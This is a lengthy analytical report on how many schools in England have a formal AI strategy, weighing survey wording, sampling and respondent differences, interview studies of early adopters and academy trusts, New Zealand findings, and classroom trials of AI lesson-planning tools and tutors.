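| June 2026 study | Published June 2026 | Probably school leaders | A formal AI strategy | 2% |
| Browne Jacobson, in Tes | Published February 2025 | Over 200 leaders | An agreed AI strategy | 9% |
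| Latham and Montacute | April 2025 | Over 10,000 teachers | A clear school-wide staff strategy on AI | 9% state, 27% private |
| *School and college voice* | November 2024 | 1,102 leaders; 1,268 teachers | Changes already made because of generative AI | 8% leaders, 5% teachers |
| IFF Research | January to May 2025 | 795 leaders | A digital technology strategy | 55% |
| IFF Research | January to May 2025 | 644 leaders with a digital strategy in place or planned | A strategy that covers, or will cover, safe use of generative AI | 45% |
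| IFF Research | January to May 2025 | 489 IT leads | A policy on generative AI | 22% |
| National Education Union | February 2026 | About 10,000 teachers | An AI policy for staff, pupils or both | 51% |
| National Education Union | February 2026 | About 10,000 teachers | An AI policy for pupils | 34% |
| *School and college voice* | November 2024 | 1,268 teachers | Has used generative AI in their role | 50% |
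| IFF Research | January to May 2025 | 1,211 teachers | Uses generative AI for school activities | 44% |
| Latham and Montacute | April 2025 | Over 10,000 teachers | Used AI in the past month | 62% |
| Crowley-Carbery and West | July 2025 | 4,452 state secondary teachers | Uses AI in subject teaching | 10% |
| *School and college voice* | December 2025 | 991 teachers | Has used generative AI in their role | 82% primary, 78% secondary |
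| National Education Union | February 2026 | About 10,000 teachers | Uses AI for day-to-day work | 76% |

### The word in the question

The largest differences in the table come from wording, because more people say yes when the requirement in the question is looser. The share of schools that plan for AI in some way is 2% for a "formal" strategy, 9% for an "agreed" or "clear" one, and about 25% for a digital strategy that covers AI. Half of teachers report some kind of policy.

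That pattern could be a coincidence, since the surveys differ in other ways too. Comparing definitions within a single survey gives better evidence, because the respondents and the date stay the same. In the IFF Research data, 52% of primary leaders had a digital technology strategy, but only 25% had it as a separate document. The others with a strategy had included it in a wider plan, such as a school improvement plan. In secondary schools, the figures were 70% and 32%. Requiring a separate document cuts the figure by more than half, and a headteacher might well take "a formal AI strategy" to mean a separate document too.

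Counting drafts matters even more, since it would raise Browne Jacobson's figure from 9% to 40%.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the word "formal". A researcher could do so cheaply by asking a random half of a sample about a "formal" AI strategy and the other half about a "clear" one, then comparing the answers. So far, the evidence shows that changing the definition can change the figure by a factor of two to four, which is about the size of the gap between 2% and 9%.

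Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 9%. Even if the June 2026 study had questioned only 100 leaders, two random samples from the same population would differ by that much only about one time in forty, and less often if the study had questioned more.

### Leaders and teachers

When the DfE asked leaders and teachers the same question in the November 2024 wave of *School and college voice*, 8% of leaders and 5% of teachers said their school had already made changes because of generative AI. Many more teachers than leaders did not know (46% compared with 12%).

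Among those who gave an answer, about 9% of both teachers (five out of 54) and leaders (eight out of 88) said their school had acted, so the gap between the two groups disappears. Nearly half of the teachers had no opinion.

The Sutton Trust's figure of 9% for state schools may therefore be too low. In that survey, 90% of state school teachers said their school had no staff strategy, which leaves only about 1% who gave another answer. Many who did not know presumably said no. If 46% of the teachers were really unsure, as in the DfE's survey, then the 9% who said yes would make up 17% of those who knew. This correction is rough, because teachers may be more aware of a strategy than of "changes", and teachers who have heard of no strategy are often right that none exists. Even so, a survey of teachers can miss many strategies.

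A survey of teachers misses some documents more often than others. The same wave asked leaders and teachers whether their school had a written strategy for developing pupils' spoken language. In secondary schools, 35% of leaders and 37% of teachers said yes, as did 50% and 48% in special schools. In January 2026, by contrast, 56% of leaders but only 33% of teachers said in *School and college voice* that their school had a flexible working policy for teachers. A spoken language strategy affects what teachers do in lessons, while many teachers will look up a flexible working policy only if they want to change their hours. Teachers' awareness of an AI strategy could follow either pattern, depending on whether anyone has explained it to staff.

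IFF Research found that 70% of secondary leaders reported having a digital technology strategy, but only 40% of secondary teachers felt that their school or trust clearly communicated its strategy to them. The teachers' figure was up from 19% two years earlier.

Leaders should know about more AI strategies than teachers do, which helps to explain why teachers can report fewer. The 2% figure probably came from leaders, yet it is lower than the figure from teachers in the Sutton Trust's poll. If it did come from leaders, the choice of respondent can't explain why it is lower.

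### Counting teachers, schools or trusts

Several organisations report a percentage of people as a percentage of schools. Archibald writes that 9% of schools have an agreed strategy, but the figure is 9% of leaders. The National Education Union says that half of schools have no AI policy, but the figure is 49% of teachers.

Leaders in Browne Jacobson's survey represented about eight schools each on average. If the 18 or so leaders with an agreed AI strategy each ran a single school, they would represent 1% of the 1,650 schools in the survey. If they each ran a trust of 30 schools, they would represent 33%. The published results don't show which is closer to the truth, so the survey is consistent with almost any figure suggested for the share of schools with a strategy.

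Surveys of teachers have a different bias: large schools count for more because they employ more people who can answer. For example, an area might have 80 primary schools with 12 teachers each and 20 secondary schools with 70 each. If four of the primaries and five of the secondaries have an AI strategy, that is 9% of schools. But those nine schools employ 398 of the 2,360 teachers, or 17%, so even a survey that every teacher answered correctly would give a figure almost twice the share of schools. At the same ratio, the Sutton Trust's 9% of state school teachers would correspond to about 5% of schools.

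This moves the Sutton Trust's result towards the 2%, but allowing for teachers who did not know moves it away again. Each adjustment changes the result by a factor of about two, and it is impossible to tell which is larger without the underlying data. The IFF Research results for leaders avoid the problem because the agency took one reply per school and weighted by type and size. Adding one question to that survey, on whether the school or its trust has an AI strategy, would produce a proper national figure.

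### The date

The surveys' different dates explain the rise in teachers' use of AI, but not the spread in the figures for strategies. The 2% figure is both the newest and the lowest. Schools do sometimes abandon plans, but a fall from 9% to 2% would mean that schools had lost most of the strategies they had in early 2025, even though AI use was growing quickly and the DfE was publishing advice on how to plan for it. In Browne Jacobson's survey, 31% of leaders had a strategy in development. If only a third of them had finished it by June 2026, the share with a strategy would have reached about 19%.

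None of these surveys has asked about AI strategies twice in the same words, so there is no trend to report. The nearest substitutes give a mixed picture:

- The share of schools with a digital technology strategy hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although more primary schools now have it as a separate document (25%, up from 17%).
- The share of leaders with any means of checking whether technology works fell from 41% to 35%.
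- The share of teachers who said their school had no AI policy for pupils was 66% in both 2025 and 2026.

The last of these is the most informative because it covers a year in which teachers adopted AI much faster than schools wrote rules for pupils. The union recorded a rise in teachers' own use from 53% to 76% that year.

Some surveys suggest that schools are making progress. Latham and Montacute cite a 2024 survey by the National Literacy Trust, a charity, in which one teacher in ten said their school had a policy on using AI. The figure from IT leads was 22% in early 2025, and the union's was 51% in February 2026. The increase may not reflect steady growth, because each survey asked different people different questions, and the union counted a policy for either staff or pupils. Crowley-Carbery and West cite analysis by Bett, which runs an education technology show, in which the share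 of schools yet to "officially" implement AI fell from 69% in 2024 to nearly half in 2025. A school can officially adopt a tool without a strategy, so the fall may show only that more schools have bought or approved software.

The lack of plans was already a common complaint before the June 2026 study. The same Tony Blair Institute paper cites earlier work by BCS, the professional body for computing, which found that many schools had no agreed approach to AI and that staff had to guess which uses were acceptable.

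### What an audit of schools' documents would add

All these surveys rely on what people say about their school, whereas an audit would start with the school's own documents. Researchers would choose schools at random, ask each for every document that deals with AI, and check them against the four points of an AI strategy: aims, responsibility, tools and training, and a way to judge results. Two people would read each school's documents separately, so that the researchers could see how often the two readers disagreed.

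Such an audit would avoid most of the problems with wording. Auditors would count a plan for AI within a digital technology strategy if it covered the four points, but not a document called "AI strategy" that only listed banned websites. They could also ask each trust for its central documents and count them for all its schools. A school would then no longer look unprepared because its headteacher had forgotten the trust's plan or never seen it.

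The audit would also show which parts of a strategy schools had, not just whether they had a complete one. The auditors might find, for example, that 40% of schools had written down a purpose for AI, 30% had named someone responsible and only 5% had said how they would judge results. Officials would then know which kind of help schools needed. No one can tell from the 2% figure alone whether the other schools have nothing at all or have a document that is missing one paragraph.

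The self-audit in the DfE's *Leadership Toolkit Transcript* can help a school spot what it has missed. But leaders rate their own work, so a demanding headteacher may give a low rating to a plan that a more lenient one would rate highly.

An independent audit would need a random sample of only about 460 schools to measure the share with an AI strategy to within two percentage points, if the true figure were about 5%. Getting the documents would be harder, because schools without a strategy might not reply, and leaving them out would inflate the result. It would help that state schools have to answer freedom of information requests, but private schools do not, so a fair comparison between the two sectors would still depend on private schools cooperating voluntarily.

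Checking documents is not enough, because a school can write an excellent strategy and then ignore it. The auditors would also need to ask teachers in the same schools whether they knew about the strategy and had changed anything as a result. The DfE's technology survey has matched staff in this way on a small scale. IFF Research received answers from both a leader and at least one teacher in 154 schools, and from a leader, a teacher and an IT lead in 59. Comparing their answers within each school would show how often staff don't know about a strategy that their headteacher reports.

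## What interviews and school visits show about how schools plan for AI

Surveys can count the schools that say they have an AI strategy, but interviews and visits are better for finding out how a school comes to write one, or why an enthusiastic school might not. Researchers have used these methods with early adopters and academy trusts in England, and with a wider range of schools in New Zealand.

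### Early adopters in England

The DfE commissioned Ofsted's *The biggest risk is doing nothing* (2025) to find out how schools and further education colleges had brought in AI. In January and February 2025, three inspectors held 21 online interviews, each 90 minutes long, and asked for no more than three people from each organisation. They interviewed leaders from five primary schools, three secondary schools, three private schools, a pupil referral unit (for pupils who cannot attend a mainstream school), four colleges, and five trusts or college groups. Ofsted looked for organisations whose leaders had spent at least a year supporting staff in using generative AI, and found them through the DfE, its own contacts and other interviewees. Going by the start dates in the report's appendix, a trust that began in March 2024 and a primary school that began that summer fell short of a year.

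Most of the others had started within a year or so of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About half mainly wanted to cut staff workload, and half to help pupils directly. Leaders who talked about workload often meant shifting staff time to other tasks rather than saving it. One secondary principal wanted office staff to spend less time spell-checking policies and more time phoning the families of pupils with poor attendance.

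Schools' aims for AI also shifted over time. Schools that were new to AI mostly kept it for staff, while those with more experience were more likely to use it with pupils, usually with the teacher demonstrating. A school that starts using AI to save planning time and later gives its pupils a chatbot probably has no record of how those pupils were doing beforehand.

Very few of the leaders had a strategy that went beyond the pilot stage. When the inspectors asked about strategy, most described why they had started using AI and what rules they had made for safe use. They had rarely decided what effect they wanted it to have on learning, teaching or workload. These schools also had approved tools and often good training, but no way to tell whether any of this was working.

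One college principal said that "anybody who's telling you they've got a strategy is lying" because AI changes too fast for a plan to last. This objection applies well to a three-year list of products, but less to a strategy that sets an aim, a responsible person and a date for checking results, and leaves the choice of tools open. Leaders need a settled aim more when new products keep arriving, because without one they have nothing to judge each product against.

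### Safety before strategy

The leaders had put much more work into safety than into long-term aims. Two of the 21 organisations had committees to approve AI tools, where network managers considered data protection and teaching leaders considered educational value. At one college, the teaching, IT and data protection teams met monthly to decide on staff requests. Some schools had a separate AI policy, and others had added AI to their policies on safeguarding, staff conduct or acceptable use. Several leaders revised these rules at least once a term.

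Primary schools generally did not let pupils use AI on their own. The exceptions had developed their own chatbots and judged them safe for children under 13. Before testing a chatbot with Year 6 (ages 10 and 11), one school trained all its staff, wrote a code of conduct and taught pupils how AI works and where it goes wrong.

A primary headteacher gave Ofsted an example of bias from a lesson in which AI produced five pictures of a doctor, all white men. Some children noticed nothing odd, but a few pointed out that there were no women and nobody who looked like them. The lesson taught pupils to question what they see. To check a marking tool for bias, schools would need a different method, such as comparing its marks with teachers' marks for different groups of pupils.

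### Why few could show an effect on learning

Most of the early adopters judged AI by asking staff and pupils for their opinions of it, or by tracking how often people used it. Some gave pupils short quizzes, but a good score might be due as much to the teacher, or to what the pupils already knew, as to the software. A few leaders whose pupils used AI had evaluated it more formally, but they looked at qualities such as independent learning rather than what pupils knew and could do.

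There were several reasons for this. Nobody had told schools which outcomes would count as success. Schools that had adopted AI to save teachers' time had less reason to look at pupils' results. One leader avoided hard measures, fearing that staff would stop experimenting if they felt judged.

Opinions are a poor substitute for evidence of what pupils learn, however. Ofsted reported that many leaders praised AI for adapting worksheets to pupils' needs. If a teacher adapts every text to a pupil's current reading age, the pupil can finish the work, and both might say that AI had helped, but the pupil may fall further behind classmates who are reading harder material.

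### AI champions

Most of the early adopters had an AI champion, typically a teacher with an interest in technology rather than an IT specialist. At one college, the champion booked half an hour to show the principal what ChatGPT could do and stayed for an hour and a half. The champion then showed each department examples suited to its work, such as adapting patients' care plans for students going into healthcare. Champions often asked what a teacher needed help with before suggesting a tool. A digital lead at one trust thought the job required seniority, knowledge of AI and an ability to explain it in plain language.

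It is hard to tell how much difference champions make. Some of the people Ofsted interviewed were champions describing their own work. The sample also included only places where AI use had spread, so it probably left out champions whose colleagues ignored them.

The same caution applies to Tes' *Why schools appointing AI champions is a game-changer* (2026). Its author, Richard Human, is head of AI at Globeducate, an international group of more than 70 schools, and runs the network of champions that he recommends. He gives examples but no measurements, though his advice is still useful. He recommends finding people who are already experimenting, then giving them protected time and a place in the staff training calendar. Without these, busy senior leaders at academy trusts in England have treated AI as a "side-hustle".

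### How academy trusts divide the work

That phrase comes from *Exploring multi-academy trust approaches to artificial intelligence* (Wielar and Andrews, 2026), a study for the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation. The researchers read 20 articles and reports on teachers' use of AI, then held two roundtables in late 2025. Fourteen trusts took part, which together run 442 schools, or about 32 each. These included almost as many secondaries as primaries, unlike schools in England as a whole. Roundtables are good for finding problems that trusts share, but participants speak in front of their peers, and nobody checks what they say against what happens in their schools.

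The participants did not think a trust could make every decision centrally. Wielar and Andrews suggest that the trust's central team might approve tools, while schools decide how to use them in lessons and how to teach people about AI. Central teams also negotiate contracts and complete data protection impact assessments, which set out the risks a tool poses to personal information.

Some trusts approve every tool themselves. Many have stopped doing this because it becomes difficult as the number of products grows, and they now offer schools guidance on choosing and using AI safely. Many of the larger trusts cover AI in their existing policies rather than in a separate one.

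A central plan may also have little effect in schools. One trust found that staff were not using its AI strategy because it meant nothing to a geography or PE teacher. It now has separate strategies for primary and secondary schools and is planning more for individual subjects. A trust leader also admitted that all the trust's schools were supposed to train staff in AI, but that this was not happening.

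### How trusts choose and test tools

Participants wanted to start with a problem and then look for a tool to solve it. But they had little good research to go on, so they relied on feedback from staff and recommendations from other schools. Some trust leaders felt they did not understand AI tools well enough to assess the data protection risks. Large trusts could negotiate with suppliers, while smaller ones struggled even to review the contracts. One trust would not let small suppliers' products become essential to its work, in case the suppliers failed.

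*Edtech decision-making and inclusive practice* (Kelly, 2025) describes similar discussions about education technology in general. The Education Policy Institute held them in summer 2025 with Sync, which supplies technology to schools and so has an interest in the subject. The trusts taking part weighed value for money, research evidence and whether a product would suit their schools. They also swapped advice in WhatsApp groups, though they recognised that members of such groups tend to confirm each other's beliefs. Uncertain annual budgets made planning harder, because new technology often needs several years of investment.

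A report from the LEO Academy Trust strongly influenced some of Kelly's participants. The trust gave every pupil a device and then reported results and attendance above the national average. A trust can exceed the national average for many reasons, and this one may have done so before it bought the devices.

The trusts that spoke to Wielar and Andrews measured results mostly through surveys, feedback and anecdotes. One participant complained that an app reported how much pupils used it but not whether they made progress. Time savings were easier to measure, but staff may understate them if they fear for their jobs.

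One trust had made a proper comparison and found that pupils who spent three hours a week on a learning app were less likely to get top grades than pupils who never used it. The trust's representative said that the app had reduced their chances, but the comparison may not support that claim. If teachers had steered struggling pupils towards the app, those pupils would have got fewer top grades anyway. Even so, the trust had a comparison group and a result it could investigate, unlike most of Ofsted's early adopters.

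### Unplanned responses in New Zealand

New Zealand's Education Review Office (ERO) evaluates schools, much as Ofsted does in England. For *Ready or not*, published in July 2026, it surveyed 472 school leaders, 859 teachers, 1,587 pupils and 889 parents early that year. It also spoke to 129 people in interviews and focus groups, and visited eight schools. ERO classed the response to AI as "unplanned" rather than "strategic" at about three in four schools. Many of these schools had no guidance for staff or pupils, and teachers often made their own rules. Meanwhile, 93% of leaders and more than 80% of teachers were using AI in their work.

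The remaining quarter cannot be compared with the 2% for England, because a school could be fairly strategic in ERO's sense without a formal AI strategy. ERO also reports that seven in ten leaders had no policy on teachers' use of AI in their teaching, but this figure includes the 41% who were developing one.

In a part of the study that is very relevant to England, ERO asked school leaders about two kinds of AI policy. New Zealand's qualifications authority requires secondary schools to cover AI in their assessment policies, but nobody requires them to have a policy on using AI for learning.

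| Policy on pupils' use of AI | Secondary leaders who had one | Primary leaders who had one |
|---|---|---|
| For assessment | 77% | 22% |
| For learning | 46% | 26% |

Secondary schools were far more likely to have the policy that the authority required, and primary schools, which faced no such rule, showed no similar gap. The requirement probably explains much of this, although secondary schools also have more reason to worry about cheating. Despite these policies, pupils described different rules from one teacher to the next, and only 43% of secondary pupils found the assessment policies useful.

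Small schools in England probably find it harder than large ones to write AI policies because they have fewer people to share the work. ERO gives this explanation for New Zealand, where 15% of small schools had a policy on teachers' use of AI for teaching, compared with 34% of large schools.

Other findings apply less well to England. New Zealand's schools largely manage themselves under their own boards, so they have no close equivalent of an English trust that can write one plan for 30 schools. Teachers' own marking also counts towards the main school qualification there, whereas most GCSE and A-level grades in England are based on exams. ERO left out private schools and schools with no pupils in Year 5 (about age nine) or above.

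ERO concludes that schools with a strategic approach to AI use it more safely and effectively. The two such schools it describes in detail are both large, urban and in well-off areas, and might have managed AI better than most even without a written plan. ERO also wants a national framework for AI in education, and describes the United Kingdom as already having a national approach. If that description is right, the national approach has not yet led many headteachers in England to write a formal strategy.

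### What willing schools cannot show

Ofsted acknowledges that its early adopters were not typical, and Wielar and Andrews report that their participants said much the same of themselves. A larger sample chosen in the same way would not show how common AI strategies are nationally. Suppose there are 20,000 schools, including 1,000 early adopters, and 100 of the early adopters have an AI strategy. The national share is 0.5% if no other school has one, and 10% if 1,900 others do. In both cases, a researcher who interviewed 21 randomly chosen early adopters would expect to find about two with a strategy, and could not tell which national share was right.

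Schools that took up AI early have had more time and more reason to plan than others, so if very few of them had a long-term strategy in early 2025, it seems unlikely that most other schools did. Some cautious schools may have planned before they allowed any AI, and Ofsted's way of choosing schools would have missed them. The interviews took place before the DfE published its leadership toolkit in June 2025, so some of the schools may have written a strategy since.

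### From scattered use to a strategy

Schools can still learn from these cases what the work involves. Ashdown Road, the hypothetical secondary school with an AI policy but no AI strategy, could borrow each step from a school or trust that has tried it.

Both of the New Zealand schools that ERO describes in detail began by surveying staff and pupils about their current use of AI. Ashdown Road does the same in January, and keeps the survey anonymous so that people will admit to breaking the rules. Of its 60 teachers, 41 use AI, and 12 of those still use free chatbots, which the policy forbids. Science teachers complain most about planning time. In March, the science department logs its planning hours for two weeks, with the maths department doing the same as a comparison.

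**Setting aims and limits.** One headteacher told Ofsted about a "pre-mortem", in which senior staff imagined that their AI project had already failed and worked out why. Ashdown Road's leaders want to cut science planning by an hour a week per teacher. In their pre-mortem, someone suggests that teachers saved the hour by accepting worksheets that were too easy, so the leaders decide that the head of science will check a sample every half-term. Like both New Zealand schools, they also rule that AI must not decide a pupil's grade.

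**All three schools made someone responsible for AI.** The New Zealand primary school chose an associate principal, who spent a sabbatical in 2024 studying AI. The secondary school had an AI lead and champions in different subjects, so its expertise did not rest with one person. Ashdown Road puts a deputy head in charge and gives a science teacher two free periods a fortnight to be its AI champion. Both keep notes that a successor could use.

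One English trust in Ofsted's study blocked AI tools while a working group tested several, then chose one for all its schools. Ashdown Road already has an assistant in its office software, so it only needs a way to handle requests for other tools. When a chemistry teacher asks for a quiz generator, the IT manager and the data protection lead check where the data goes, and the head of science compares it with the assistant. They turn the request down because the generator does little that the assistant can't.

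The New Zealand secondary school trains staff in separate groups for beginners, intermediate users and advanced users, and includes AI in its induction for new staff. Ashdown Road has only ten science teachers, so it runs two groups on a training day in September. Each teacher plans a lesson for the following week and looks for mistakes in what the AI assistant produces.

**Review.** The English trust that tested several tools surveys its pupils and teachers twice a year. Ashdown Road does too, and adds a comparison group, as the trust with the learning app did. Both departments log their hours again the following March.

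| Weekly planning time per teacher | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (using the assistant) | 6.0 hours | 4.8 hours | −1.2 hours |
| Maths (not taking part) | 5.5 hours | 5.2 hours | −0.3 hours |

The science teachers' saving beat the school's target, but maths teachers also saved 0.3 hours, perhaps because the timetable changed, so the assistant probably accounts for only about 0.9 hours. In July, the deputy head gives the governors both sets of figures and the science test results, which are about the same as last year's. The governors agree to continue for another year and ask whether the maths teachers would like to join. With ten teachers and one year of tests, they cannot tell whether the assistant has affected what pupils learn, and would need larger trials to find out.

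## What classroom trials show about planned and unplanned use

The trials described below tested decisions that an AI strategy might contain, such as which tool to use, how to set it up, what guidance to give teachers and who supervises pupils. None of them tested whether having a strategy changes anything. Researchers could test that by choosing schools at random, helping half of them to write a strategy, and comparing the two halves a year or two later.

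Random allocation should make the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the tool. Few studies of AI in schools meet this standard. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 by November, with the fastest growth in studies of tools that pupils use.

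### Help with lesson planning

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in England's schools, has paid for two on lesson planning. The earlier one is now mostly of historical interest, because it took place in the summer term of 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5, and very few of the teachers had regularly planned with AI before. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial recruited 259 teachers of Year 7 and Year 8 science (ages 11 to 13) from 68 schools. In half the schools, teachers used ChatGPT with an online guide written by the consultancy Bain & Company, and in the other half they planned without generative AI.

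All the teachers recorded their planning time in weekly diaries for ten weeks. In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week planning these lessons and the other group spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers taught roughly five hours of these lessons a week and used ChatGPT for only about a third of them. The saving was therefore about 15 minutes for each hour of teaching planned with ChatGPT.

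The trial can't show whether the guide helped, because the same teachers received both the guide and ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT for more lessons and did well in a quiz on using it effectively spent less time planning. Training might explain that, but well-organised teachers may also plan faster and score higher without it. A panel of science teachers, who did not know the purpose of the project, saw no difference in quality between the two groups' resources, but it had fewer examples than the researchers wanted, and the teachers in the trial had chosen which ones to send.

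The later trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson-planning assistant, in the autumn term of 2025. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a sample of 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. The comparison group avoided Aila but could use any other AI tool, which is closer to how teachers work now. Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, and their resources were no worse.

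Some features of the trial may have exaggerated the saving. Teachers timed themselves and knew which group they were in. Both groups also agreed not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Comparison teachers who normally relied on the site therefore lost a source, while the others could use Aila instead.

The time saving is also puzzling given how little teachers used Aila. According to EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, 81% of the Aila group tried it at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the term went on. For a teacher with 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and each would have to save nearly half an hour to account for the whole saving. This is plausible if teachers used Aila only for lessons they had to plan from scratch. Otherwise, something else probably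 produced part of the saving.

The low use may be the more important result for a school writing a strategy. Teachers planned most lessons without the tool, even though it is free and fits the national curriculum, partly because they adapt old plans more often than they write new ones. A school that had first asked its staff how they plan might have chosen a different tool. Newer teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most, but they may also find it hardest to spot the tool's mistakes. They may need a colleague to check its output.

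A trial due to start in February 2027 will test guidance separately. EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a plan to randomly assign subject departments in colleges either to receive a short guide to Copilot or to plan as usual, with AI if they like. Every college must already have an AI policy that permits Copilot for planning, so the trial will measure what guidance adds to a policy, but not the effect of the policy itself.

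### Less workload, but the same hours

Saving time on planning does not necessarily shorten a teacher's week. In June 2026 YouGov polled 1,033 UK teachers for the education technology show Bett, which has an interest in the subject. Kenney reported the results in August in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Among teachers who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, 40% said it had made no difference and 9% said it had added to their workload. Only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more.

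These answers are compatible, since AI can make a job less tiring without shortening the day. Most teachers said other demands took up the time they saved. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial also typically spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, or used it to reduce their overall workload. Neither planning trial showed whether teachers went home earlier.

The poll is weaker evidence of AI's effects than the trials, because each teacher had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But the poll covered the whole job, which matters more to a tired teacher than the time spent on one task. A school that wants shorter hours would have to decide what teachers should stop doing and protect the time they save. The DfE plans to judge its £23 million testbed for education technology partly by its effect on workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers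 say AI has not reduced their hours*. The department will learn more if it records total hours as well as time per task.

### Open chatbots and restricted tutors

The best-known trial with pupils compared an open chatbot with one set up to teach. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, and the results were published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It took place in one large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a restricted version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. The table shows the main results, taken from KQED's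 *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Restricted tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the open chatbot as a crutch. The restricted tutor largely prevented the harm but did not raise test scores. A school that looked only at practice work would have judged both tools a success, and most of the early adopters Ofsted interviewed had no better measure. The trial covered one school, one subject and a 2023 model, so the 17% may not apply to a homework club in Leeds, but the gap between practice and test scores is a more general warning.

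More recent comparisons of guided and unguided use have had conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, describes one from 2026 in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. One group had only lecture slides, another also had an AI assistant, and a third had the assistant with a structured method for writing prompts. On a test without AI, the guided group scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides-only group, and the unguided group scored 0.09 above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and 0.86 is a very large effect in education.) With only about 32 students in each group, the uncertainty is roughly 0.5 standard deviations either way, so the benefit of guided use could be much smaller.

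In another trial in the same review, guidance brought no benefit. On a 15-question exam taken without AI, students who had previously used AI freely scored 0.04 standard deviations above the control group, and those who had guided access scored 0.12 below it. Neither result differed reliably from zero. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions.

"Guided" can mean a method for writing prompts or a chatbot that withholds answers, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect. A strategy that promises only "guided use" therefore leaves the most important choice open. A trial in Sierra Leone assigned 48 maths classes either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. The classes assigned to Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, but no class used an ordinary chatbot,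 so the trial can't show how much the guidance contributed.

EEF plans three trials for spring and summer 2027, which should give English schools better evidence after that year. In one, Year 10 pupils in up to 63 schools will revise science with AI in guided mode, with AI in standard mode, or without AI, and take an unaided test one to two weeks later. Another will compare Gemini's guided mode with ordinary maths homework in up to 51 schools.

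### AI tutors in UK secondary schools

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the learning platform Eedi report a trial of an AI tutor under much closer supervision. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools used Eedi for maths. When they got a question wrong, 91 of the pupils received a written hint and the other 74 chatted online with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

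| Support after a mistake | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best test of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. The supervised AI's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a range from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6%. They did not use an outside test. They also followed pupils only briefly, and each pupil in the tutoring group could meet both kinds of tutor, so the trial can't show the effect of months with either kind.

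The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's 3,617 draft messages with at most a tiny edit. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because the AI kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. A later review found only five factual errors, but it covered only the messages that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any errors in messages they left unchanged. The trial also had no group using the AI unsupervised, so its results don't show what would happen if a school left pupils alone with the same software.

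Eedi and Google DeepMind have since begun a larger trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, names a standardised maths test as the main outcome. On 1 December 2026, Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

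Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, helped pupils score higher in a trial where no human tutor checked its messages. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned pupils in Years 9 and 10 to revise for 30 minutes a week for four weeks, using either Medly or other resources of their choice. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 in the final test, compared with 11.39 for the other group, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% range 0.18 to 0.48).

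Of the 929 pupils who started, 285 (30.7%) did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the Medly group. If weaker Medly pupils were especially likely to leave, the results would overstate the tutor's benefit. The comparison also mixes the effects of AI and planning, because Medly pupils had a set task each week while the others chose what to do. Good worksheets set by a teacher might have produced part of the gain without any AI.

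Most products lack even this much evidence. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot found many firms make claims that are impossible to substantiate. A school whose strategy is to choose tools on evidence may therefore have very few to choose from, unless it plans small trials of its own.

### From a good set-up to a good strategy

The trials give schools reason to care how they set up AI. Results varied with whether the software gave away answers and what tasks pupils had to do, and in the Eedi trial a tutor corrected many of the AI's mistakes. School leaders can decide all of these things in an AI strategy. But the researchers changed the set-up directly, and a strategy changes it only if leaders choose well, teachers know what they chose, and pupils use the approved tool instead of a chatbot on their phones.

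Any of these steps can fail. Kenney reports that only 18% of teachers in schools with a written AI policy said they understood it well. If a strategy persuaded a third of a school's science teachers to adopt a tool that works as well as Medly did, and changed nothing else, the average gain across the school's science pupils would be about 0.11 standard deviations, a third of the gain in the trial. The school would get the same benefit without a strategy if those teachers found the tool themselves.

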